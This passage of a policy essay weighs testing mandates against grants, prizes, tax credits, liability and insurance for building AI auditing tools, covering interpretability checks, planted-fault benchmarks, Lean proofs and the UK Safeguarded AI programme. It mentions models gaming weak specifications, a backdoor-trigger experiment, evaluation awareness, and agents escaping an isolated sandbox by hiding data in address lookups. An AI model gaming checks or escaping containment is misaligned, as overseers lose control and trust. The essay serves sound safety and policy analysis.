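Laboratory research preceded the law by several years. Amodei dates the early work to 2014, when researchers studied networks that recognise images, and Anthropic's founders made interpretability a central part of the company in 2021. The newer tools came from the same research programme, and outside academics and fellows helped develop some of them. The law may have encouraged this work somewhat after 2025, but the main ideas were already in use.

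Safety policies did more to bring these tools into regular use than to get them invented. Anthropic's policy required tests for dangerous abilities before the release of Opus 4.6, while the study of the model's internals was an experiment in a separate part of the assessment. Still, Anthropic developed its agent for finding worrying behaviour specifically for the Claude 4 assessment, which gave the researchers a deadline and a real model to work on.

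Commercial use has had a smaller role so far. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released the sparse autoencoders that Sheshadri and colleagues used, and Anthropic has invested in interpretability startups. Every developer also wants to fix faults that annoy customers, such as replies in the wrong language. Amodei saw a market in lending, where the law requires explanations for mortgage decisions and so keeps opaque models out. But lenders could meet that requirement by using simpler models, and it did not produce the tools described here.

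The dates therefore suggest that these tools didn't need a testing requirement to get started, though a requirement might still help now. In 2023, the alignment researchers who wanted developers to prove that they understood their models had no agreed way to test that understanding. Planted faults now provide one, but only for the kinds of fault that people know how to plant.

### Guidelines for relying on the results

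An auditor needs to know whether to believe a developer's internal evidence. Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, describe two peer-reviewed studies that examined the same mechanism in a neural network and reached contradictory conclusions. A third study found that each was partly right and that their methods made them impossible to compare. The studies used small networks trained on an algebra problem, where explaining the result should be much easier than in a frontier model.

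Lan and colleagues list several common mistakes and a check for each:

| Mistake | What an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|
| An explanation that fits the examples shown but fails on others | Results on new and deliberately altered inputs |
| Results only from favourable cases | Randomly chosen cases, with the failures reported |
| No check that the method can fail | The same method run on a random network, where it should find nothing |
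| A correlation presented as a cause | An intervention, such as patching or removing the component |

For the calendar fault, the third check would be to run the feature search on a network with scrambled weights. If the search still found a "made-up data" feature behind the cheating, the engineer should distrust her original finding.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failures and criticisms of published work, and where experts gradually turn the lessons into written guidelines. They want the guidelines to set minimum requirements and stay open to revision, and they warn against trusting the system before people have tested it in practice. Medicine and biology developed reporting rules in a similar way, once researchers had enough experience to know which details mattered.

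This approach would be slow, and it depends on researchers spending time on work that earns them less credit than a new paper. It would also check a study's methods more than whether a tool catches faults. A developer could follow every guideline and still use a tool that misses most planted behaviours, so an auditor would also want to know its success rate on models like those in AuditBench. This rate would need regular updating, since developers could train their tools on the published faults.

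## Machine-checked proofs written by AI

An auditor who relies on an interpretability tool has to wonder how many faults it misses. A machine-checked proof avoids that doubt for the statement it proves, because a computer has checked every step. Until recently, specialists had to write these proofs by hand, which made them too expensive for nearly all software. AI systems can now write many of them, but people still have to decide what to prove.

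### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, which is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. The user states a theorem and supplies a proof, often as instructions such as "split this into two cases". Lean expands the instructions into a complete chain of elementary logical steps. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

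Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a user can safely accept one from an AI system they do not trust. They still have to trust three other things:

- **The specification**, which is the formal statement of what the program should do. The kernel compares the proof with this statement and has no access to what its author meant.
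- **The checker.** The kernel could contain a fault, or the proof could rely on an extra assumption that somebody added. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and gives only a warning. A careful reviewer looks for these gaps and runs a second checker that other people wrote.
- **The model of the world.** A proof about a program usually assumes that the computer runs the program correctly and that its inputs are what they appear to be.

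### A small example

Suppose a company lets an AI agent open files for its employees, and a short function decides whether to allow each request. Only a file's owner and the people on its list of readers may open it. In Lean, the function could be:

```
def mayRead (u : User) (f : File) : Bool :=
  u.id == f.owner || f.readers.contains u.id
```

The symbol `||` means "or". The specification is that whenever the function answers yes, the user is the owner or is on the list. If the function answers yes, at least one side of the "or" must be true, so the proof has two cases. If the left side is true, the user is the owner, and if the right side is true, the user is on the list. The proof covers every user and every file. A company with 10,000 employees and a million files has 10 billion combinations, far more than a tester would try. If the programmer had typed "not equal" instead of "equal"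 on the left, the first case would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

The specification is still poor, because a function that never answers yes, and so refuses everybody, satisfies it. The company can fix this by requiring the function to answer yes exactly when the user is the owner or a listed reader.

But the stricter specification also fails to account for people who leave. Dana resigns on Friday and the company suspends her account, but her name stays on the lists of readers. On Monday the function lets her in, and the proof is still valid. If a programmer fixes this by adding a check for suspended accounts, the new function can't be proved to meet the specification, because it refuses somebody on the list. A person has to notice that the specification is wrong.

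Other problems lie outside the function. It can't distinguish a thief with an employee's password from that employee, and a backup program might read the disk without calling the function. To rule out such a bypass, engineers would have to prove that every route to a file passes through the check, as Schell wanted for his security kernel.

### Why proof was too expensive

An operating system's kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the computer, so a fault there can defeat every check in the software above it. seL4 is a very small kernel, and its developers in Australia proved that its C code matches its specification. In 2009 they reported that designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, and that proving its roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20.

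About nine of the 20 person-years went into reusable tools and methods. The other 11 produced three to four lines per person per working day, compared with two to six for specialists in the Orange Book's time. Linux has more than 30 million lines, so proving it at seL4's rate would take nearly 40,000 person-years, even with the tools already built. Intel could afford proof because it spread the cost over millions of identical chips, but few software projects can do that.

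The proof was useful in practice. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme she directs, Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. That work was part of HACMS, a Pentagon research programme. She also says that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, which she expects AI to change.

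### What AI can prove about programs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary language models formal specifications and asked them for programs with proofs. Software checked each answer for known ways of cheating, such as leaving the placeholder "sorry" in the proof, and then a verifier checked it. If an answer failed, the model read the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in all.

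Models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44 per cent of tasks in Verus, a similar system for the Rust language, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the proof. Part of the gap may come from differences in the tasks, since more than half of the Lean tasks came from a collection that the other two languages lacked. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, the best success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

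Each problem in these tests came with a formal specification. *VERINA* (2025), another benchmark, tests AI on writing the code, the specification and the proof, both separately and end to end. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites end-to-end success rates of 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.88 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on 687 programming problems in Rust. The paper's own system, which also runs on Opus 4.7, reached 7.79 per cent, but it had more attempts and could repair its mistakes.

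Vempaty and colleagues also found that a high verification rate can mean very little. They rebuilt an earlier team's system with Opus 4.7, and Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of its answers to a standard set of Python problems. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9 per cent of the programs referred to a separate specification, though a program can also state its goal inside its own code. The example in the earlier team's prompt also lacked a statement of the intended result. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate, not the earlier system.

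A program can also meet a specification that is too weak. If the task is to find the largest number in a list and the specification requires only that the answer be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes. Vempaty and colleagues designed their system to reject programs that did not refer to a specification, but 11 to 15 per cent of the programs it verified failed hidden tests.

They recommend testing the specification too, by running it on answers already known to be right or wrong. If it accepts a wrong answer, it is too weak. In the file example, a tester could check whether the specification rejects a case in which Dana opens a file on Monday, but only if somebody thinks of that case.

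### OpenAI's mathematical proofs

The clearest evidence that AI can write long formal proofs comes from mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped put the proofs into Lean, but that AI generated the mathematical arguments. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model found the solution in about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

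On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. The three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Proof assistants catch the kind of sign error that breaks an argument.

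Independent checking has been patchy:

| Result | Machine-checked proof | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September | Yes | A Cambridge team found that the Lean proof differs from the paper, but probably solves the problem |
| 372 groups of results, October | 42 per cent | By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems |
| First part of the Yang–Mills problem, October | Yes, about a million lines | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean version matches the problem |
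| Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, November | Yes, on three separately written checkers | No public record of a full human review |

The Cambridge finding comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. Whether or not they did, a reader who trusted the paper because it came with a Lean proof would have been relying on a check of something other than the paper's proof. The last row, from Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), concerns which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently.

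Human experts can't keep up with the volume. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable but worries about the half or more without Lean proofs.

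The Yang–Mills case suggests how auditors might divide the work. The problem asks whether a theory that physicists already use is mathematically sound. The physicists checked that the Lean version matched that question and left the logic to the computer. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI chose the committee that did the check, so it was not fully independent. The physicists could compare the Lean version with an official problem statement, whereas an auditor of a company's file permissions would first have to establish what the company wanted.

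### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and other researchers proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach that uses proof to control what AI systems do in the world. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system will meet the specification as long as the world behaves as modelled.

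Suppose an AI system controls the pump on a water tank ten metres deep. In the world model, inflow raises the level by at most one metre an hour, and the pump can lower it by two. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A small program, the gatekeeper, checks the level every hour and forces the pump on if the water is at eight metres or more. If the level is below eight metres, it will be below nine an hour later even if the AI leaves the pump off. If the level is between eight and nine metres, it will fall by at least a metre. A tank that starts below nine metres therefore stays below nine, whatever the AI does. The proof covers only the gatekeeper, the pump and the water, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI.

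Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that proof was the only way to control AI more capable than people, mainly because even the most capable AI cannot do something mathematically impossible. People can also use proofs from an AI system they do not trust, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. As AI gets better at mathematics, proofs should become easier to produce, so the progress that makes AI more dangerous would also help to contain it.

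In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) wanted to build proof checking into computers through proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s. Software arrives with a proof of its safety, and the computer refuses to run it if the proof fails. He argued that this could stop people who ignore regulations, and would need no authority to issue certificates. He also wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross his red lines. If companies can't make confident statements about their systems, he said, the reason is the technology they chose.

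### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, which describe the physical world only roughly. The tank model leaves out almost everything, including storms. If a storm raises the water by four metres in an hour, a tank holding just under eight metres of water overflows, even though every step of the proof was correct. Dickson thought the worst threats from AI were far too complicated to model. Proving that an AI system running a laboratory will never make a dangerous virus, for example, would seem to require predicting what any new genetic sequence does in the human body.

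Omohundro's answer is to design systems whose safety depends only on parts that engineers understand well. A laboratory machine might make only sequences from an approved list. The proof would then cover the check against the list and the hardware that enforces it, and would not require a model of the human body. But the machine would also block harmless new sequences, and a biologist would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list.

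Dickson also objected that a proof has to start from a description of the situation, and nobody can measure or list everything that may matter in the physical world. Omohundro agrees that testing is often enough when the test cases resemble real use and nobody is trying to cause harm. But attackers look for unusual cases, such as strange characters that confuse a program or a message too long for the memory set aside for it. Omohundro expects AI to make such attacks much more common, and concludes that developers will have to prove important systems secure before deploying them.

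The disagreement is partly about different kinds of input. An engineer can define a program's possible messages as all strings of characters up to some length, and a proof can cover them all, including those nobody has thought of. No similar definition covers every storm, broken valve or saboteur that might affect a water tank. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for physical systems and fairly weak for software. A language model's inputs are easy to define, but its harmful outputs are not, so a proof has nothing precise to rule out.

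Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with modelling the physical world before it became dangerous. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, but that is little evidence either way about whether it can help with such modelling.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has put £59 million into trying to make this approach work. The original plan, which Dalrymple directed, was to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs and build "gatekeeper" AI systems to control the risks from other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). The intended uses included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains.

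In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected no winners, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to the tools that AI systems would use to write, store and check proofs. It expected AI companies to develop the capability without its money, even though no law required them to.

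ARIA later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan assumed companies might not make AI with serious dangerous uses openly available, an assumption that proved wrong. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The programme now funds teams to build and verify security-critical software, and has offered money to others to attack such software. Applications to build and verify software remain open, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as water systems and power grids, which now often send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. The programme is due to end at the end of 2027, so most of its results are still to come.

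Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train models on the tools. He argues that a model will find it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That holds only if the specification is good, because a model can exploit a weak one without cheating the checker. Ammann treats this as a central problem. She wants tools that show the odd cases and hidden assumptions in a specification, because people still have to trust that the specification is right.

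### Which requirements these tools could support

A regulator could reasonably begin with the software around a model, where engineers can write exact specifications:

| Part of the system | Property to prove | What the proof would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | An agent opens only the files its user may open | Whether the user should have had access |
| Isolation | A program under test can contact only approved addresses | Routes missing from the specification, and hardware faults |
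| Message handling | No message can make the software write outside its own memory | Whether a message persuades the model to misbehave |
| Records | The software logs each action before carrying it out | Whether anyone reads the log |
| Shutdown | After a valid stop command, the software starts no new task | Copies running on other computers |

Isolation is the most pressing property to prove, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment in July. A proof would have helped only if its specification covered the route they took. For instance, if a rule blocks web pages but lets a computer look up internet addresses, a program can still smuggle out data by hiding it in the names it looks up.

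The requirement would also have to be narrow. Most of the tasks that Bursuc and colleagues used involved a single function, while a data centre runs millions of lines of code. A company with skilled engineers and current AI could meet a rule that covered one small component, such as the program that grants permissions. A rule covering everything that a frontier model touches would be technology-forcing, and a developer might meet it by proving something trivial about each part.

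To prevent that, an evaluator who did not write the specification should approve it and test it with deliberately faulty versions of the software. If the specification accepts a version that lets Dana in, it fails the test. The evaluator should also rerun the proof on a separate checker, which takes little work. The law could let the developer choose Lean, Dafny or a later system, so that nobody has to amend it when a better one appears.

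These methods don't extend to the model's own conduct. Verifiers that work on small neural networks cannot yet handle a large language model, and nobody has a formal definition of honesty. If a company allows an agent to email its customers, engineers may be able to prove that the agent emails nobody else, but they can't prove that what it tells the customers is true.

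## Mandates compared with funding, prizes and liability

Proof tools improved without a testing law, mainly because of research funding and AI companies' own ambitions. To get better tools for problems that proof can't solve, a government could fund their development, offer prizes, or make developers liable for harm their systems cause. Economists have compared mandates with funding most closely in pollution control, where they have decades of patent data.

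### Scrubbers for power stations

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes the gas by mixing the waste gas with a substance, such as limestone, that reacts with the sulphur dioxide. Britain had commercial scrubbers from 1926, but American power companies preferred tall chimneys that spread the gas over a wider area.

*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) counts American patents for controlling sulphur dioxide. There were no more than four in any year before 1970, although the federal government had paid for research since 1955. After Congress ordered national limits in 1970, the yearly count never fell below 76. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to 16 during the 1970s.

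Taylor and colleagues then compared how well the rises and falls in patenting were explained by demand from customers who had to obey a law and by the supply of public research money. In their broader set of patents, the timing of laws explained 39 per cent of the variation, and research spending explained 4 per cent. In a narrower set with irrelevant patents removed, the timing of laws explained 64 per cent and spending almost nothing.

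The comparison somewhat favours the laws, because Taylor and colleagues used their own judgement to decide in which years inventors were probably responding to one. Much of what the money bought also doesn't show up in patents. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at a government-owned power station that Taylor and colleagues call key to the scrubbers now used worldwide. The EPA later raised its research spending because power companies were resisting the rules and it needed to prove that scrubbers worked. The law therefore led to some of the research funding, as well as creating customers for scrubbers.

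Customers also supplied experience. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that crews sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Each time the total electricity produced with scrubbers doubled, the cost of running them fell by about 17 per cent. Using interpretability tools well may take similar practice, since the agents in AuditBench sometimes had a good clue and didn't follow it up.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that a government that funds research and waits for mature technology before requiring anything will probably wait a long time. They recommend funding research and setting strict standards together.

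### What a fixed target did

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur dioxide. A 1977 law required most new coal plants to remove 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide, or 70 per cent if their emissions were already low, and a company gained nothing by buying a scrubber that did better. Of the scrubbers installed under this rule, 44 per cent removed exactly 90 per cent and only 17 per cent removed more.

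In 1990 Congress replaced the removal requirement with permits that companies could trade, so a company that removed an extra ton could sell the permit for it. Among scrubbers installed in the 1990s, 73 per cent removed at least 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, and Popp found that patents from that decade had contributed to this. But there were fewer patents than before the change, partly because many companies could meet the new limits by buying low-sulphur coal, which had become cheap.

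Taylor and colleagues give permit trading less credit, because the best scrubbers were already removing 95 per cent of sulphur dioxide by 1989. Both findings can be right, since Popp measured the scrubbers that American plants installed, and the best available ones often removed more than the law required.

A law that required developers to find 90 per cent of planted faults could have the same result. Toolmakers would look for cheaper ways to reach 90 per cent, and nobody would have a reason to pay for tools that found 95 per cent.

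### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991, Harvard business professor Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) separates three claims that people often confuse. The "weak" version is that well-designed rules lead to innovation. The "strong" version is that this innovation often more than covers the cost of compliance. The "narrow" version is that flexible rules encourage more innovation than prescriptive ones.

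The strong version of the Porter hypothesis has the least support. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect on productivity or competitiveness. The OECD describes the evidence on the hypothesis as inconclusive so far.

Only the weak version of the Porter hypothesis matters for whether a testing requirement would produce tools, and the evidence for it is stronger. One early study found that companies spent 0.15 per cent more on research when their pollution control costs rose by 1 per cent, but did not obtain more patents overall. Later studies that counted only environmental patents generally found an increase, as did the study of car exhaust patents. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined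 58 papers and also found a generally positive effect on environmental innovation.

Rules can also keep old equipment in use. Ambec and colleagues cite a study finding that air pollution rules left American power companies with older plants, probably because the strictest requirements applied only to new ones. An AI law that covered only new models would similarly encourage developers to keep modifying a model they had already tested.

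This evidence comes from industries where inspectors could measure emissions with an instrument in the chimney. It supports the claim that a binding rule creates demand for inventions, provided that someone can measure compliance.

### Rewards for safety work

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes encouraging safety work with rewards. He thinks American politicians are unlikely to pass strict AI rules soon, and that nobody yet knows enough to write good ones. His proposals are:

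- Tax credits for companies that do safety research.
- Tax credits for customers who buy AI systems with a safety certificate, perhaps 10 per cent of the price.
- Government contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for companies that lead on safety, and patents that let them charge competitors a modest fee for using their methods.
- Public honours, including a presidential medal for about three organisations a year.

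Arbel's model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which helped pay for treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, but the credit made neglected diseases a better use of it. He sees the same problem in AI and says OpenAI promised one safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1 or 2 per cent.

The orphan drug subsidy operated alongside a testing requirement, since a company still had to show the FDA that its drug worked before selling it. Without such a requirement, an AI company could claim a similar credit for a tool that never found a fault.

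Arbel admits that auditors would struggle to tell safety research from ordinary work on making models more capable. He thinks elaborate cheating schemes would gain companies too little to be worthwhile, but a company could simply relabel research it was already doing. With a 20 per cent credit, relabelling $100 million of that research as safety work would earn the company $20 million without changing what its researchers did.

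The credit for customers would create demand more directly, as energy-efficiency credits did for appliances. Foreign manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify, and Arbel hopes foreign AI developers would do the same. But somebody would have to certify the AI systems, and nobody can yet reliably certify two of the properties he wants covered, resistance to deception and interpretable reasoning. The customer credit would therefore need the same tests as a mandate.

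Arbel's evidence for public honours is also weak. He cites a federal award for quality management, which one study credited with benefits 820 times its cost, and a workplace safety programme whose members have about half the usual injury rate. Well-run companies are the most likely to apply for either, so the figures may largely reflect which companies took part. Developers already tune models to do well on other leaderboards, which casts doubt on Arbel's belief that companies can't fake a place on a public safety leaderboard.

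### Research money, prizes and promises to buy

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* mainly recommends that Congress fund interpretability research through the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also proposes that government experts look for security weaknesses in AI systems and that interpretability researchers try to fix them. Agencies buying AI for important uses would favor interpretable systems by treating opacity as a cost.

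The buying preference depends on ranking systems by how interpretable they are, which the memo concedes is currently difficult. It also concedes that standard measures may be premature. Buyers may not follow a ranking anyway, since Pentagon offices often waived their security requirements to get newer computers.

A research grant pays for effort, so it suits a problem that nobody knows how to solve, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use the result. The Federation of American Scientists also lists prizes and advance market commitments, which pay for results. Under an advance market commitment, a sponsor promises to buy a product at an agreed price if somebody makes one that meets a specification. In 2009 governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to a pneumonia vaccine for poor countries. Two companies already had vaccines in late development, so the promise probably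 increased production more than it encouraged invention.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was a prize contest close to what AI auditing needs. Teams built automated systems to find and repair faults that the organisers had planted in widely used software. According to DARPA, the teams found 37 per cent of the planted faults in the semifinal and 86 per cent in the final a year later. They also found 18 faults that nobody had planted. Better language models probably account for some of the improvement, but the contest also gave the teams a deadline, a score and a common set of programs.

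DARPA could run the contest because the software was public. A contest to find faults in a frontier model would need its developer to hand over copies or run the entrants' tools itself.

### Small models for outsiders

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a smaller "analog" model within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters, be trained on the same data, and then be trained further to imitate the large model. Outside researchers could develop fault-finding methods on the analog, and the company could apply them to the original.

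This works only if a method developed on a small model also works on a large one. The main evidence is an experiment in which researchers planted a fault that made a model misbehave almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. They found a pattern of internal activity that suppressed the fault in a model with 500 million parameters, then trained a small network to translate that pattern for two other models, the larger with 3 billion parameters. With the translated pattern, the fault appeared less than 5 per cent of the time in both.

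The larger model in that experiment was six times the size of the original, but an analog with 8 billion parameters would have to stand in for a model perhaps 125 times its size. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models may behave in ways that small ones don't. Evaluation awareness could be one of those behaviors, and the analog would then be least useful for the faults that are hardest to find by other means. All four of the proposal's authors work at Martian, which does interpretability research, and one of them also worked on the experiment.

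They estimate that an analog would cost about $93,000, but this looks far too low. The estimate is based on 5,700 chip-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters, while Meta reported using 1.3 million for its Llama 3 model of that size. At the prices in the estimate, that would cost about $16 million, and the proposal requires the analog to learn from all of the frontier model's data. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model could still afford it.

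An analog would also help attackers, because a trick that defeats its safeguards might work on the original. Upadhyay and colleagues would limit the analog's size and require a security check before release. Researchers already have large public models to practise on, including the one that Sheshadri and colleagues used for AuditBench. An analog would be more useful than these models only to the extent that it shared the private model's particular faults.

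### Liability and a model of testing

A government could make developers pay for any harm they cause and let them choose their own precautions, instead of telling them how to test. Intel's loss on the Pentium shows that this can work when customers can easily prove a fault. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) use a mathematical model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* to study when it would work for AI.

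The model has one developer and many households. The developer chooses how far its system departs from existing ones. A more novel system is more useful, but its possible harms are more uncertain, and some of the harm falls on people who never use it. The developer can release the system to everyone at once, or try it on a small group first and then decide whether to continue.

Suppose the developer of an AI system lives in a town of 1,000 people. A licence is worth $100 to its buyer, but each one sold has a 1 in 100 chance of costing everyone in the town $50. The expected harm from one licence is therefore 50 cents per person, or $500 in all, so the system isn't worth releasing untested. But the developer collects $100 per licence and expects to lose only 50 cents.

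If the developer had to pay for all the harm to the other 999 people, it would expect to pay $499.50 per licence and would want to test first. But a company can't pay more than it has, so suppose its bill can't exceed its revenue of $100 per licence. If the harm occurs, it owes $49,950 per licence but pays only $100, so its expected bill is $1 and it releases the system to everyone. Over-confidence has a similar effect even with unlimited liability, because a developer that believes the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 expects to pay only about $5 per licence.

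The regulator could charge developers in advance for expected harm, but it would need to know how much risk each developer sees, and developers would have a reason to misreport it. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator require a trial when the risk is uncertain and approve the system only if the results are good enough. In the town, a trial that revealed the outcome in advance would keep a harmful system off the market and let people have a harmless one.

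Guerreiro and colleagues call this policy second best. A developer might still build a system more novel than is good for society, because once the system exists, the regulator will want to approve it if the trial goes well. But testing doesn't have to reduce novelty. In one of their examples, the best policy with a trial allows a system about 18 times as novel as the one an unregulated developer would choose.

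The result depends on some generous assumptions. The developer has no competitors, a release can be reversed, and in the main version a trial on a tiny group is as informative as a trial on the whole population. A release could not be reversed if a frontier model copied itself or helped to start an epidemic, and a small trial could be less informative if the model recognised it. The analysis also assumes that a useful test already exists. It gives a good reason to require such a test, but it doesn't show whether the requirement would lead anyone to invent a better one.

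### Insurance and Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have sometimes created tests that no law required. In 1894, when electric lighting was spreading quickly and bad wiring was causing fires, the electrical engineer William Merrill opened a testing laboratory in Chicago with money from fire insurers. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark still appears on American electrical goods. Insurers had a strong interest in accurate tests because they paid when dangerous equipment passed. Electrical codes and federal workplace rules later required tested equipment in many settings, which spread a test that insurers had already paid for.

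Electrical fires suited insurers because they were common enough to show which products were dangerous, engineers could reproduce faults on a bench, and a fire in one building seldom affected a building across town. Insurers have no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. If an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use the same model, one fault could lead to 10,000 claims at once. Insurers would probably limit their cover or exclude such losses, which would leave the same gap as limited liability.

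Insurance is more promising for ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. Insurers could collect claims, learn which tests predict them and charge careful companies less. Like the German association that insured the boilers it inspected, they would lose money if they relied on a bad test. A tool that proved good at finding the faults behind these claims might also help find rarer and more serious ones.

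### One goal compared

These approaches are easier to compare against a concrete goal. Suppose that an outside group plants hidden faults in some copies of a frontier model and leaves others clean. A toolmaker who doesn't know which copies are faulty must find the faults without flagging the clean copies. If the tool found all of 29 planted faults, we could be 95 per cent confident that it would find at least 90 per cent of faults of the same kind. Making enough copies wouldn't be a great obstacle, since each would need only some further training.

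| Approach | Who pays | Who can use the frontier model | Who judges the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Taxpayers or donors | Researchers whom the developer admits | Other researchers |
| Prize or promise to buy | The sponsor, if a tool succeeds | Entrants, if a developer agrees | The sponsor |
| Tax credit for research | Taxpayers | The developer's staff | Tax auditors |
| Analog model | The developer | Outsiders get only the small version | Anyone, on the small version |
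| Liability and insurance | The developer and its insurer | Whoever the insurer insists on | The insurer, then the courts after harm |
| Testing mandate | The developer | Evaluators named in the law | The regulator or a licensing body |

Grants are the best way to pay for early work, because a researcher can fail several times without losing the money. A prize is better once the test faults are ready and the scoring rules are fixed. Neither gives outsiders access to frontier models. METR, for example, has generous donors but still depends on developers for access.

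A mandate could require every developer to supply copies, including developers that would never volunteer. It would cost taxpayers little and make the results comparable between companies. The developer shouldn't plant the faults itself, because its toolmakers might learn what the faults are. The outside group could train the faulty copies inside a secure enclave like the one AVERI and Google used, though training there would be harder than running a test.

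A mandate would also give toolmakers repeat customers each time a developer releases a model, whereas grants and prizes end. Pollution scrubbers, for example, became reliable partly because power companies had to keep running them.

Tools could stop improving once they meet a mandate's pass mark, as scrubbers seem to have done under the 90 per cent rule. The regulator could instead publish each tool's detection rate without setting a pass mark, so that customers and insurers could favour better tools. A sponsor could also pay a bonus for each fault a tool finds that earlier tools missed.
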